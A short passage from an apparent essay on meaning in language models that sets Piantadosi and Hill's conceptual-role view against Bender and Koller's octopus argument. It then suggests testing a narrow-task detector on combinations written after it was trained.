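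Piantadosi and Hill could count such an arrangement as part of a conceptual role. Bender and Koller would still ask what connects it to the speaker's intent. They argue that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people constantly have new things to communicate. A detector with one narrow task has a smaller version of this problem. Evaluators can measure how well it handles new combinations by testing it on ones first written after it was trained.
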